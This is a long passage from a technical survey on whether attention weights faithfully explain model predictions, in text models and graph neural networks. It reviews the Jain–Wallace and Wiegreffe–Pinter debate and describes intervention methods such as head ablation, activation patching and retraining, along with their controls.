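"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the word when the attention weights are held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is removed. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of the pairs.

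The table gives averages for some tasks, with a range where the classes differed. In the last column, the encoder processes each word separately.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
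| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not agree strongly or consistently with standard measures of importance. They considered the models that encode each word separately too simple to be of much interest. But the last column suggests that much of the disagreement arises when the encoder mixes information between words, as message passing does between nodes.

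#### Different weights, same prediction

To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and reran the rest of the model each time. For many texts, the typical change in the output was small even when one word had originally received a large weight. In the film review, the median change was 0.006.

They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the problem is

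$$\max_{w'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(w',w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y(w'),\hat y(w))\le\epsilon$$

where $w$ holds the original weights, $w'$ the alternative ones and $\hat y$ the predicted probabilities. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Jain and Wallace set its limit $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they have no word in common. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum.

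Diabetes was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the record were reliable signs of diabetes, so moving attention away from them removed the evidence.

They also acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth, and that other kinds of attention might give different results.

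### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model. Without the rescaling, the layer's output vector could have been much smaller in magnitude than any produced in training.

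Serrano and Smith's models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. In their main model, the final attention layer combined sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In 8.7 percent of texts on the topic task, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in 1.3 percent. However, across the four datasets, neither removal changed the class in 84 to 90 percent of texts. Serrano and Smith attribute this to texts often repeating the evidence, as when several sentences of a question each show that it is about sports.

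They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. Removing them in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than removing them at random. Ordering them by gradient, which here measures how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight, often took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixed words or sentences, texts where the gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

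In models without a recurrent encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions, spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors, so a model can lose several of those vectors and still make the same decision.

This suggests that attention weights should rank nodes more reliably in the first layer of a parallel hybrid, where the vectors are still unmixed, than after several rounds of message passing. Serrano and Smith tested only text models with a single row of weights, so for graphs this is still a prediction.

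### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the consistency results convincing but made two objections to the argument about exclusivity. One was that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text. In a trained model, the weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights.

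Their other objection was that an explanation need not be the only one. The model computed one set of weights and used it to make the prediction, and an account of that set is not false just because another set would have worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four experiments on the two-class tasks, using the same type of LSTM.

#### Equal weights

If a model does just as well with equal attention weights, its learned weights are poor evidence of why it made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained models that weighted all words equally. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on the IMDB film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on the other three tasks. They wrote, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," and dropped the two news tasks from the remaining experiments, including the newsgroup task on which Jain and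 Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

#### Different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the attention weights were similar across models. On the diabetes dataset, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so it is less surprising that a deliberate search found very different weights there.

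If retraining produces different attention weights, the weights from one run are poor evidence of a general relation in the data. They may still describe how that model made its prediction.

#### Weights transferred to a simpler model

In the third experiment, a simple network processed each word separately and then combined the words using weights from another model. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores, and the weights in the last row come from a model trained to attend differently from the original.

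| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

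That result supports a claim about learned structure, but it does not establish why the LSTM made a particular prediction. The simple network receives only the word, while the LSTM receives a vector that also contains the word's context, so a weight could be useful to both models for different reasons.

#### Adversaries trained as whole models

For their last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The training objective was

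$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w_a\,\|\,w_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The KL term grows as their attention weights move apart, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts against matching the predictions. Unlike the alternatives of Jain and Wallace, all the new weights had to come from one set of trained parameters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries, models meant to reproduce the original model's outputs with different attention weights. On IMDB, an adversary reached an F1 of 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their attention weights was 0.405. On SST, the adversary's weights could move almost any distance from the original's without further reducing the agreement between their outputs. But the earlier experiment, which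 changed the weights separately for each text, had produced much larger differences in attention for the same change in output. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, though less easily than that experiment suggested.

They also point out that the adversaries' weights were poor guides for the simple network on three of the four tasks. This is weaker evidence against the adversaries than it may seem, because an adversary can move information from one word into another word's vector and attend to it there. Its weights would then be poor guides for a network that processes words separately, even if they accurately showed which vectors the adversary used.

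### Faithfulness and plausibility

For Wiegreffe and Pinter, whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation should be faithful, plausible or both. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), which takes this definition of plausibility from Jacovi and Goldberg, notes that an explanation can have either property without the other.

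Suppose a hybrid classifies a Cora paper about neural networks and gives most of its attention to another paper on the same subject. The map looks plausible, but it is not a faithful account of the prediction if the second paper's value vector is close to zero. A faithful explanation might instead point to a paper on an unrelated subject, because the model had learned to rely on a word that happens to appear in it, and few readers would find that explanation convincing.

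Exclusivity matters less for plausibility, since people can find two different explanations convincing. But plausibility has to be tested on people, and neither side did so. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) cites a study by Akula and Zhu in which showing people attention did not increase their trust in a model compared with methods that did not use attention.

Plausibility is an especially weak test for a GAT because the mask guarantees that all the weight goes to linked papers and the node itself. A reader who expects linked papers to matter will therefore find the map convincing.

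The two sides disagree less about faithfulness than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if very different weights can produce the same prediction, attention alone does not show how the model reaches its output from its inputs. They say their adversarial models should make anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation more cautious. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention does tend to correlate with the importance measures, though only weakly.

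### Testing consistency on graphs

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes direct counterparts of the importance measures for graphs. The edge gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an edge's strength, and occlusion measures how much the output changes when the edge is removed.

Consider a GAT with one layer and one head that multiplies the collected vector by fixed numbers $g$ to get its output, $y=g\cdot z_i$. If we scale the message from node $j$ by a factor $\omega_{ij}$, initially 1, and keep the attention weights fixed, the edge gradient is

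$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \omega_{ij}}=w_{ij}\,(g\cdot v_j)$$

The gradient is therefore the attention weight multiplied by the effect of that neighbour's value vector on the output. If this effect is the same for every neighbour, ranking the neighbours by gradient or by attention weight gives the same order. Otherwise the rankings can differ, even in such a simple model. In a deeper model or a hybrid, information also reaches the output by other routes, so the rankings can differ for more reasons.

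The simplest case is a node whose neighbours all have the same value vector. Suppose node 3 of the path graph gives nodes 2, 3 and 4 attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each value vector is the single number 2. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors, which is also 2.

| Measure | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edge gradient | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
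| Change in output if the weight becomes 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Change if the other weights are then rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge gradient agrees perfectly with attention, but under occlusion no single node matters. Removing an edge from a GAT has the effect shown in the last row because the softmax runs again over the remaining nodes, whose weights still sum to 1. The prediction depends only on whether at least one of the three nodes is present.

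Attention can pass the consistency test at a node under one measure and fail it under another. A low correlation with occlusion may show only that the neighbours are interchangeable. A high correlation with the edge gradient may arise because the attention weight is one of the two factors in the gradient's formula.

Other importance measures also disagree. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that methods for explaining AI models tend to disagree. Gradients are not always a good standard for graph models. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by taking the edges within two hops of a node and masking the 10 percent with the largest gradients. The score is high if the model loses confidence in its prediction without these edges but keeps the prediction when the other edges are masked instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, edges chosen by a GAT's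 gradients scored 11.3 points higher than random edges on Cora, but only 3.4 points higher on Citeseer. For GraphSAGE, a graph network without attention, the differences were 30.2 and 12.0 points.

Guo and colleagues did not test attention weights, but their results suggest that we should not assume a GAT's gradients are right when they disagree with its attention on Citeseer.

How a researcher combines the attention maps also affects how well they explain a prediction. On Cora, Shin and colleagues' GATT predicted the effect of changing an edge far better than a plain mean of the same attention weights. A consistency test may therefore fail because of how the researcher combined the maps.

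### Testing exclusivity on graphs

If all of a node's permitted sources have the same value vector $v$, every row of attention weights gives the same output, because the weights sum to 1:

$$z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v=v$$

Exclusivity then fails completely. A softer version holds when the values are merely similar. If we replace the weights $w$ with $w'$, the output can change by at most

$$\|z_i-z_i'\|\le \tfrac12\sum_j|w_{ij}-w'_{ij}|\;\cdot\;\max_{j,k}\|v_j-v_k\|$$

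Changing the attention weights changes a node's output by at most the share of the weight that moves times the largest distance between any two value vectors. If node 3 attends to nodes 2, 3 and 4, whose values are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, changing the weights can move its output by at most 0.2. The predicted class stays the same unless the node is already close to the boundary between classes.

Many real neighbourhoods come close to this case. In Cora, most citations link papers on the same subject, and such papers often share words. The exact attention weights may matter even less in the later layers of a graph network, after message passing has made linked nodes more alike.

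When this happens, the neighbours can matter a lot as a group while the differences between their weights explain almost nothing. The differences matter more if one neighbour has information the others lack, as a few words did in the diabetes records. If three neighbours have values of 0, 0 and 1, raising the weight on the third from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.8.

#### Fixed and learned weights

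The study by El and colleagues approximates Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. Two of the study's models differ only in whether the weights on neighbours are fixed or learned. With one layer and one head, both had an accuracy of 0.85 on Cora. On Chameleon, accuracy was 0.45 with fixed weights and 0.57 with learned ones.

The Cora model does as well without learned attention weights, so its attention map is an unpromising explanation by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard. Chameleon is a better test case. Only about a quarter of its links join pages of the same class, so a model may gain more from choosing between neighbours. Even there, the difference in accuracy with and without learned weights does not show which weights mattered for which prediction.

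The fixed weights are the GCN's factors of $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, which also don't give each neighbour an equal share. For a page with 100 neighbours that each have four neighbours, they sum to 5, whereas learned softmax weights always sum to 1. Some of the difference on Chameleon could therefore come from the size of the collected vector. A fairer control would give each neighbour an equal share of a total weight of 1, as Veličković and colleagues did on protein graphs.

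#### Weights a graph model could produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing attention weights by hand is even stronger for the original GAT. A search that treats each row separately could easily rank the same source nodes differently in different rows, which no original GAT head can do. An adversarial test for a GAT should therefore change the model's parameters instead of its attention weights.

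Global attention has fewer restrictions, and Brunner and colleagues' result implies that many different attention rows would give the same output. But if the keys stay fixed, a row depends only on its query, so a head whose queries have 64 numbers can produce only a family of rows with at most 64 dimensions.

If the head's output also has 64 numbers, keeping them all the same would usually remove this freedom. Keeping Cora's seven class probabilities the same fixes only six independent numbers, so many different attention rows could still give the same prediction. Retraining the whole model would allow more alternatives, because the keys and values could also change. Exclusivity is therefore particularly hard for the global part of a hybrid to satisfy.

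### Positions in recent graph research

Some graph researchers reject attention weights as explanations and build models that do not need them. In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) say the weights do not reliably give faithful attributions. They cite the 2019 dispute, whose experiments were on text, and the GAT's fixed ranking of source nodes.

One system answers biomedical questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph, encoding it and passing the result to a language model. Its encoder replaces the usual graph network with one that computes each node's contribution separately, scales it by a learned function of hop distance, and adds up the results, so every node's contribution to the encoder's output is known exactly. With the smaller retrieved graphs, the system's first answer was correct for 28.5 percent of questions, compared with 29.7 percent for a graph attention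 network (GAT). With larger ones, it scored 29.3 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for the GAT and 34.1 percent for another graph network.

However, exact contributions did not explain the whole system. When Kor Sade and colleagues gave the language model a text description of only the 25 nodes with the largest contributions, the score on the larger graphs fell from 29.3 to 21.2 percent. Some nodes that added little to the encoder's output were still useful in the text because they connected the others. A faithful explanation of one component can still omit something the final answer depends on, which is also a risk with a hybrid's attention map.

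#### Training attention to be concentrated

Other researchers find attention useful if training makes it more selective. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) studies teams of three to five simulated robots. Each robot is a node, and a single GATv2 layer combines the messages between them. The tasks are to reach assigned positions, pass through a narrow gap and find a landmark.

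Kailas and colleagues treated the attention weights as an explanation of the robots' actions and compared it with two other methods. On their main measure, an explanation scored higher if removing the edges it highlighted changed the actions a lot and keeping only those edges changed them little. With ordinary training, attention scored lower than GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the part of the graph most informative about the prediction. They then added a penalty for high entropy, which encouraged each robot to concentrate its attention on a few others. With this penalty, attention scored best on all three tasks, and the robots generally performed about as well as before.

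Part of this improvement may simply reflect how the score responds to more concentrated weights. The explanation keeps each edge in proportion to its attention weight. If this scales the messages, then with four equal weights the explanation keeps a quarter of the combined message and the complement keeps three quarters. With all the weight on one robot, the explanation keeps the entire message and the complement keeps nothing, which can raise the score.

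In a model with one attention layer and no other route for messages, a robot with an attention weight of zero cannot influence the receiving robot's action at that step. In a hybrid, a low weight does not rule out influence, because message passing can deliver the same information.

Kailas and colleagues also argue mathematically that lower entropy separates the explanation from its complement. They measure the distance between the two as $\sum_{i,j}|2w_{ij}-1|$. For one robot in a team of four, the distance is 2 if its weights are equal and 4 if all the weight is on one robot. But it is still 2 if the weight is split evenly between two robots, although the entropy has fallen from two bits to one. The distance grows only once a weight exceeds one half, so the argument does not cover every reduction in entropy.

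*i-WiViG* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a graph network that classifies images. The network's training includes a term that encourages sparse edge weights. The paper scores explanations by adding and deleting edges in order of importance, and a higher score indicates a more faithful explanation. On a set of scene photographs, the network's edge weights scored 0.51, compared with 0.21 for GNNExplainer and 0.04 for GSAT, which adds random noise to attention during training. The models had similar accuracy.

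#### Making attention easier to read

Magister and Liò review the dispute and conclude that researchers must treat attention with care. Their own graph layer uses attention in a form meant to be easier to interpret. It has a single head and calculates weights from concepts, which are groups of similar nodes, instead of from raw features. It also uses the original GAT's scoring rule, which ranks nodes in the same order for every receiving node, because a single ranking is easier to understand.

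The layer combines attention with fixed weights from the graph:

$$w_{ij}^{\text{total}}=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}+\gamma\,w_{ij}$$

The model learns $\gamma$, so a reader can see how much attention contributes to the total weight. Training pulls $\gamma$ toward 0.8, so a high value is partly the researchers' choice. Magister and Liò kept the fixed weights because attention between concepts alone did not capture the graph's structure well in early experiments. Their main measures, accuracy and how well the concepts predict the labels, do not test whether the attention weights are faithful.

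#### Common ground

Both sceptics and researchers who use attention consider a heat map alone insufficient evidence of why a model made a prediction. Those who find attention useful restrict the model, train it to attend selectively, or check the attention weights by removing inputs. Outside graph research, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation of a model's predictions about which laws apply to a case, but still tests whether removing the sentences with the largest weights changes the prediction.

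Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and reach a similar position. They regard attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test by changing the model. They require more than Wiegreffe and Pinter, who also accept evidence from a simpler model and, for plausibility, from human judgement.

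## Testing a reading by changing the model or its input

An attention map suggests which nodes a prediction depends on. In the earlier example of the path graph 1–2–3–4–5, one head gives node 1 attention weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60 over nodes 1 to 5. A researcher might take the 0.60 weight on node 5 as the reason for node 1's predicted class. The researcher can test this reading by changing the model or its input in several ways, each of which supports a different conclusion.

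| Change | What an effect establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete node 5 or the edge 4–5 | The prediction depends on that part of the input | Whether attention or message passing delivered the information |
| Set the weight of 0.60 to zero and rescale the row | The prediction depends on this weight | Whether the same holds for other inputs |
| Give the head equal weights | The prediction depends on how the head distributes its attention | Which weights matter |
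| Switch off the attention branch | The trained model uses the branch | Whether it uses particular links or only a general average |
| Copy the head's output from a run on another input | The head carries information that differs between the inputs | How the head obtained that information |
| Retrain without global attention | Global attention improves accuracy in this architecture | How the original model makes its predictions |

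### Deleting nodes and edges

Deleting node 5 prevents its features from reaching node 1 by any path. Deleting only the edge 4–5 stops message passing from node 5, but node 1 can still receive its features through global attention. If node 5 matters only through a first-layer attention weight, deleting the node should change the prediction, but deleting the edge should not.

Deleting an edge changes more than one message. In a GCN, node 4's degree (counting its self-loop) falls from 3 to 2, which raises the factor on node 3's message to node 4 from 0.33 to 0.41. Laplacian positional encodings and distance biases also depend on the edges, so the global attention weights may change too. To isolate the effect of losing the message, a researcher can keep the original degrees, encodings and biases.

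### Changing one attention weight

Setting a single weight to zero is a narrower test. If the researcher then rescales the rest of the row to sum to 1, the head's output changes by

$$z_i'-z_i=\frac{w_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\,(z_i-v_j)$$

The effect is large if the weight is large and node $j$'s value vector differs from the row's weighted average. In the example, removing the weight of 0.60 multiplies the other four weights by 2.5.

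#### Recovering a search algorithm

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) changed single weights to work out how a transformer searches a graph. Their graphs have directed edges that never form a loop. The model reads a list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and predicts the next node on a path to the goal. It has six layers with one head each and no message-passing branch.

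Randomly generated graphs usually required only one or two steps of search, and a model trained on them failed on longer searches. A model trained on equal numbers of short and long searches was almost perfect.

For each input, the analysis had five steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and the score of the predicted node.
2. In the last layer, set each weight in the final token's row to zero. In a separate run, raise it to the largest weight in the row and rescale. Mark the weight as important if either change lowers the prediction's score by more than 0.4.
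3. Make the same two changes in the earlier layers. Mark weights that lower the score or alter the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, change node names and token positions in the input to find out what information the query and key depend on.
5. Connect the important weights into a graph of the computation, and drop any that have no explained path to the output.

Saparov and colleagues suspected that each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges two such sets. In the path 1→2→3→4→5, node 1's set would at first contain only node 2. The first layer would add node 3 from node 2's set, and the second would add nodes 4 and 5 from node 3's set, which has also grown by then. The distance covered can double at every layer.

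On 2,000 unseen inputs, the analysis found this algorithm in the trained models in almost all cases, but not in a model with random weights. This is good evidence of learned structure, because the pattern recurs across inputs, depends on training and affects the output. It does not rule out other methods working alongside the algorithm, because the analysis discarded attention steps that did not fit it. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also use other rules on some inputs.

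The approach takes a lot of computation. Six maps of 128 tokens contain about 98,000 weights per input, whereas a single global head on Cora has 7.3 million in each layer. On a graph of that size, a researcher would have to limit the test to a few rows.

#### When the lowest weight carries the information

Saparov and colleagues found that in some layers a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and that the information came from that one token. They therefore raised attention weights as well as removing them.

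For example, suppose a head has to pass node 1 the information that node 5 is the goal. Each node's value vector has five entries, with a 1 in the position matching the node's number and zeros elsewhere. The head gives nodes 1 to 4 a weight of 0.2475 each and node 5 a weight of 0.01, so its output is the list of these five weights. A feed-forward layer then multiplies each entry by −4, adds 1 and sets negative results to zero.

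| Version of the row | Weight on each of nodes 1–4 | Weight on node 5 | Signal for each of nodes 1–4 | Signal for node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2475 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Node 5's weight set to zero | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Node 5's weight raised to the row's largest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The signal clearly points to node 5, which receives the least attention. Setting its attention weight to zero makes the signal slightly stronger, so a deletion test would make the weight look unimportant. But raising the weight removes the signal. Node 5 affects the output through its key, which produces the low weight, and hardly at all through its value vector.

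On a heat map, this row would look almost even, with one dark cell. The mechanism is more plausible in small graphs and small GAT neighbourhoods than in a global head on Cora, where an equal share is only 0.0004, so later layers would have to amplify a tiny gap.

### Replacing or removing a head

Replacing a head's attention weights with the equal weights of its baseline map removes the differences in weight between nodes but keeps the head's value vectors. If the output hardly changes, the head's usefulness does not depend on the pattern in the map.

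*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied this test to Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's active genes as input. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their weights matched known regulatory links between genes. The outcome measure was the AUROC for predicting which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene.

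| Change to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Equal weights in the 5 best-matching heads | 0.704 |
| Equal weights in the 10 best-matching heads | 0.703 |
| 20 best-matching heads removed | 0.703 |
| 50 best-matching heads removed | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads removed | 0.697 |

Only removing randomly chosen heads had a significant effect, and Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The interventions did change the model's internal vectors, so the lack of effect was not caused by a failure to run them.

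The position of the heads could still explain the result. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov obtained from the attention weights in layer 13. If every score in the table came from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not change the scores. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly at the baseline. The match with known links was best in late layers, so many top-ranked heads may be in layers too late to affect the score, while random heads come from all layers. A better control would be to remove random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones.

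The test is also meaningless if the code mistakenly zeroes entries after the output matrix has mixed the heads' outputs. Suppose two heads output the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the matrix turns them into $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Setting $a$ to zero before the matrix gives $(b,\ -b)$, which correctly removes the first head. Setting the first entry to zero after the matrix gives $(0,\ a-b)$, which still depends on both heads.

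Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for the language model GPT-2 small. The effects measured with the wrong and the corrected code correlated at only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Multi-head attention in GraphGPS mixes its heads in the same way, so the same error could occur there.

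### Switching off the attention branch

In a parallel hybrid, a researcher can set the attention update to zero in every layer, much as Carotti did with the Performer's updates. The rest of the model then receives sums that did not occur in training. Replacing the update with an average is a less extreme change. An average over the nodes of the same graph removes only the differences between nodes and keeps information about the whole graph, while an average over many training graphs removes that information too.

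If the predictions barely change when the average is taken over the same graph but change substantially when it is taken over many graphs, the branch mainly supplies a summary of the graph, and the differences between the rows of its attention map matter little.

Replacing the outputs of attention heads with zeros can also give a different result from replacing them with averages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both because the rest of the model stays active and may preserve the result when the selected heads output zero. The result may still change when the same heads output their average from the opposite condition.

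### Copying values from another run

Activation patching replaces the output of one part of a model with the output the same part produced on another input. For example, take two copies of the path graph that differ only in node 5's features. The hybrid gives node 1 a probability of 0.9 for some class in graph A and 0.3 in graph B. The researcher runs the model on graph B but inserts one head's output for node 1 from the run on graph A. If the probability rises to 0.6, the head has transferred half of the difference:

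$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}}-y_B}{y_A-y_B}=\frac{0.6-0.3}{0.9-0.3}=0.5$$

The inserted vector comes from a real run, so it is usually more natural than a vector of zeros. But the rest of the model may never have received it alongside these other vectors.

The size of the effect depends on the layer in which the researcher inserts the values. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) copied the final token's vector between prompts based on a grid and prompts based on a ring, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the normalised effect was 0.60 in layer 16, 0.86 in layer 26 and 0.99 in layer 30. The model has 32 layers, and a vector this close to the output largely determines the next token, so the near-complete transfer in layer 30 does not show that the model works out the graph there.

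A stricter version tests what the copied values mean. If a hybrid uses only the class of node 5, replacing that node's value vector with one from another node in the same class should leave the predictions unchanged. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used a systematic form of this test, called causal scrubbing. They consider it stronger evidence about a component's role than activation patching, which shows only that a component affects the output.

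#### Degree, rings and shortest paths

*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026) combines activation patching with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test what information a vector contains. The transformer in the study receives a graph as a series of node and edge tokens. It learned to count each node's edges, identify nodes that belong to a ring and predict shortest-path distances.

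The work was presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, but its abstract on the conference website differs from the one on the authors' lab website.

| | Conference website | Laboratory website |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T5 encoder | Encoder in the style of TokenGT |
| Degree | Early layers compute features similar to degree, and the model uses them directly | Probes can read the answer from early layers |
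| Ring membership | The model gathers evidence from nodes outside rings and does not detect cycles | Probes can read the answer from early layers |
| Shortest path | One head copies information about adjacent nodes, and later layers refine a distance | Early heads route information between adjacent nodes, and one head in the middle appears to select a breadth-first search tree |

Both abstracts describe a sequence of steps with one important head for shortest paths, but they differ on what that head does. Neither abstract has a date, so it is unclear which account is final. A breadth-first search tree connects each node to one that is a step closer to the start.

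A test on the path graph could distinguish these two readings. If the head copies from adjacent nodes, node 3 should attend to nodes 2 and 4 wherever the search starts. If it selects a search tree, node 3 should attend to node 2 when the search starts at node 1, and to node 4 when it starts at node 5.

The conference website's account of ring membership is another reason to be cautious about reading maps directly. A model that relies on nodes outside rings may attend to nodes that seem wrong and still give the right answer.

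According to the laboratory's abstract, heads also took on clearer roles when the researchers trained the model on the same graphs with their nodes in different orders. A head's apparent role can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the training data.

### Retraining without global attention

Switching off a branch shows whether a trained model relies on it. Retraining the model without the branch gives the remaining parts a chance to compensate, so it tests whether the architecture needs the branch. Chowdhury and Lupo Pasini (2025), in *When Does Global Attention Help?*, compared four kinds of model on seven datasets, six chemical and one of protein networks. The models used message passing alone or combined it with extra chemical and structural features, global attention, or both. The researchers tuned the settings for every version and reported the best trial. The first five rows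 give the average absolute error, where lower is better, and in the last two rows higher is better.

| Dataset | Message passing | With extra features | With attention | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC | 0.198 | **0.125** | 0.327 | 0.182 |
| QM9 | 0.036 | **0.033** | 1.552 | 2.116 |
| TMQM | 0.0020 | **0.0011** | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |
| PCQM4Mv2 | 0.141 | **0.125** | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| NIAID | 0.0451 | **0.0392** | 0.0458 | 0.0397 |
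| PPA, accuracy | 65.2% | 63.8% | 53.2% | **67.0%** |
| molPCBA, average precision | 0.155 | 0.167 | **0.184** | 0.182 |

Global attention clearly improved the best result on only two datasets. On NIAID, a dataset of atomic charges in porous crystals, the model with both additions had a squared error about 2 percent lower than the best model without attention, but a slightly higher absolute error.

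Chowdhury and Lupo Pasini conclude that hybrids help most with properties that depend on long-range interactions. Their results only partly support this. On TMQM, the target is dispersion energy, which they list as a long-range effect, but the best model had no global attention. Attention did help on PPA, but that dataset consists of networks of associated proteins, not atoms.

The models also differed in more than attention. Those with attention could have at most three message-passing layers, while the others could have six. On ZINC, adding attention without the extra features reduced the model from about 111,000 parameters to 62,000. On QM9, the predictions of both attention models correlated almost perfectly with the true values despite their large errors, which suggests a problem with scale or offset more than a lack of information. The best score on molPCBA, 0.184, is below the 0.227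 that the GraphTrans paper reports for a graph network without a transformer, so better message passing might have matched the gain from attention.

If adding attention does not improve a hybrid's accuracy, long-range links in its attention map are not evidence that the task requires them, though the trained model may still use them. If accuracy does improve, the gain may come from access to distant nodes in general rather than from the learned weights. Retraining with equal attention weights on all nodes would separate these two effects.

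### Controls

A random deletion of the same size serves as a control, showing how much damage to expect from any deletion. The control should remove a similar amount of attention as well as the same number of items. In the example row, removing the weight of 0.60 multiplies the other weights by 2.5, while removing a weight of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.05. For deleted nodes, the control should also match the number of edges and the hop distance from the target.

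Huang's study shows how to choose and test heads. The language model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words, and Huang removed one head at a time. Huang used half of the examples to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to measure that damage. Using the same examples for both steps would have exaggerated the damage, because some heads look important by chance.

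On the second half, removing one of the five chosen heads at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for single heads from random sets of five, and 0.051 for single heads from sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen ones. None of 1,000 random sets had an average drop as large as that of the chosen heads.

This did not establish that the heads were specific to copying. Huang also measured the effect on arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p=0.078$). A larger repeat gave weaker evidence ($p=0.274$).

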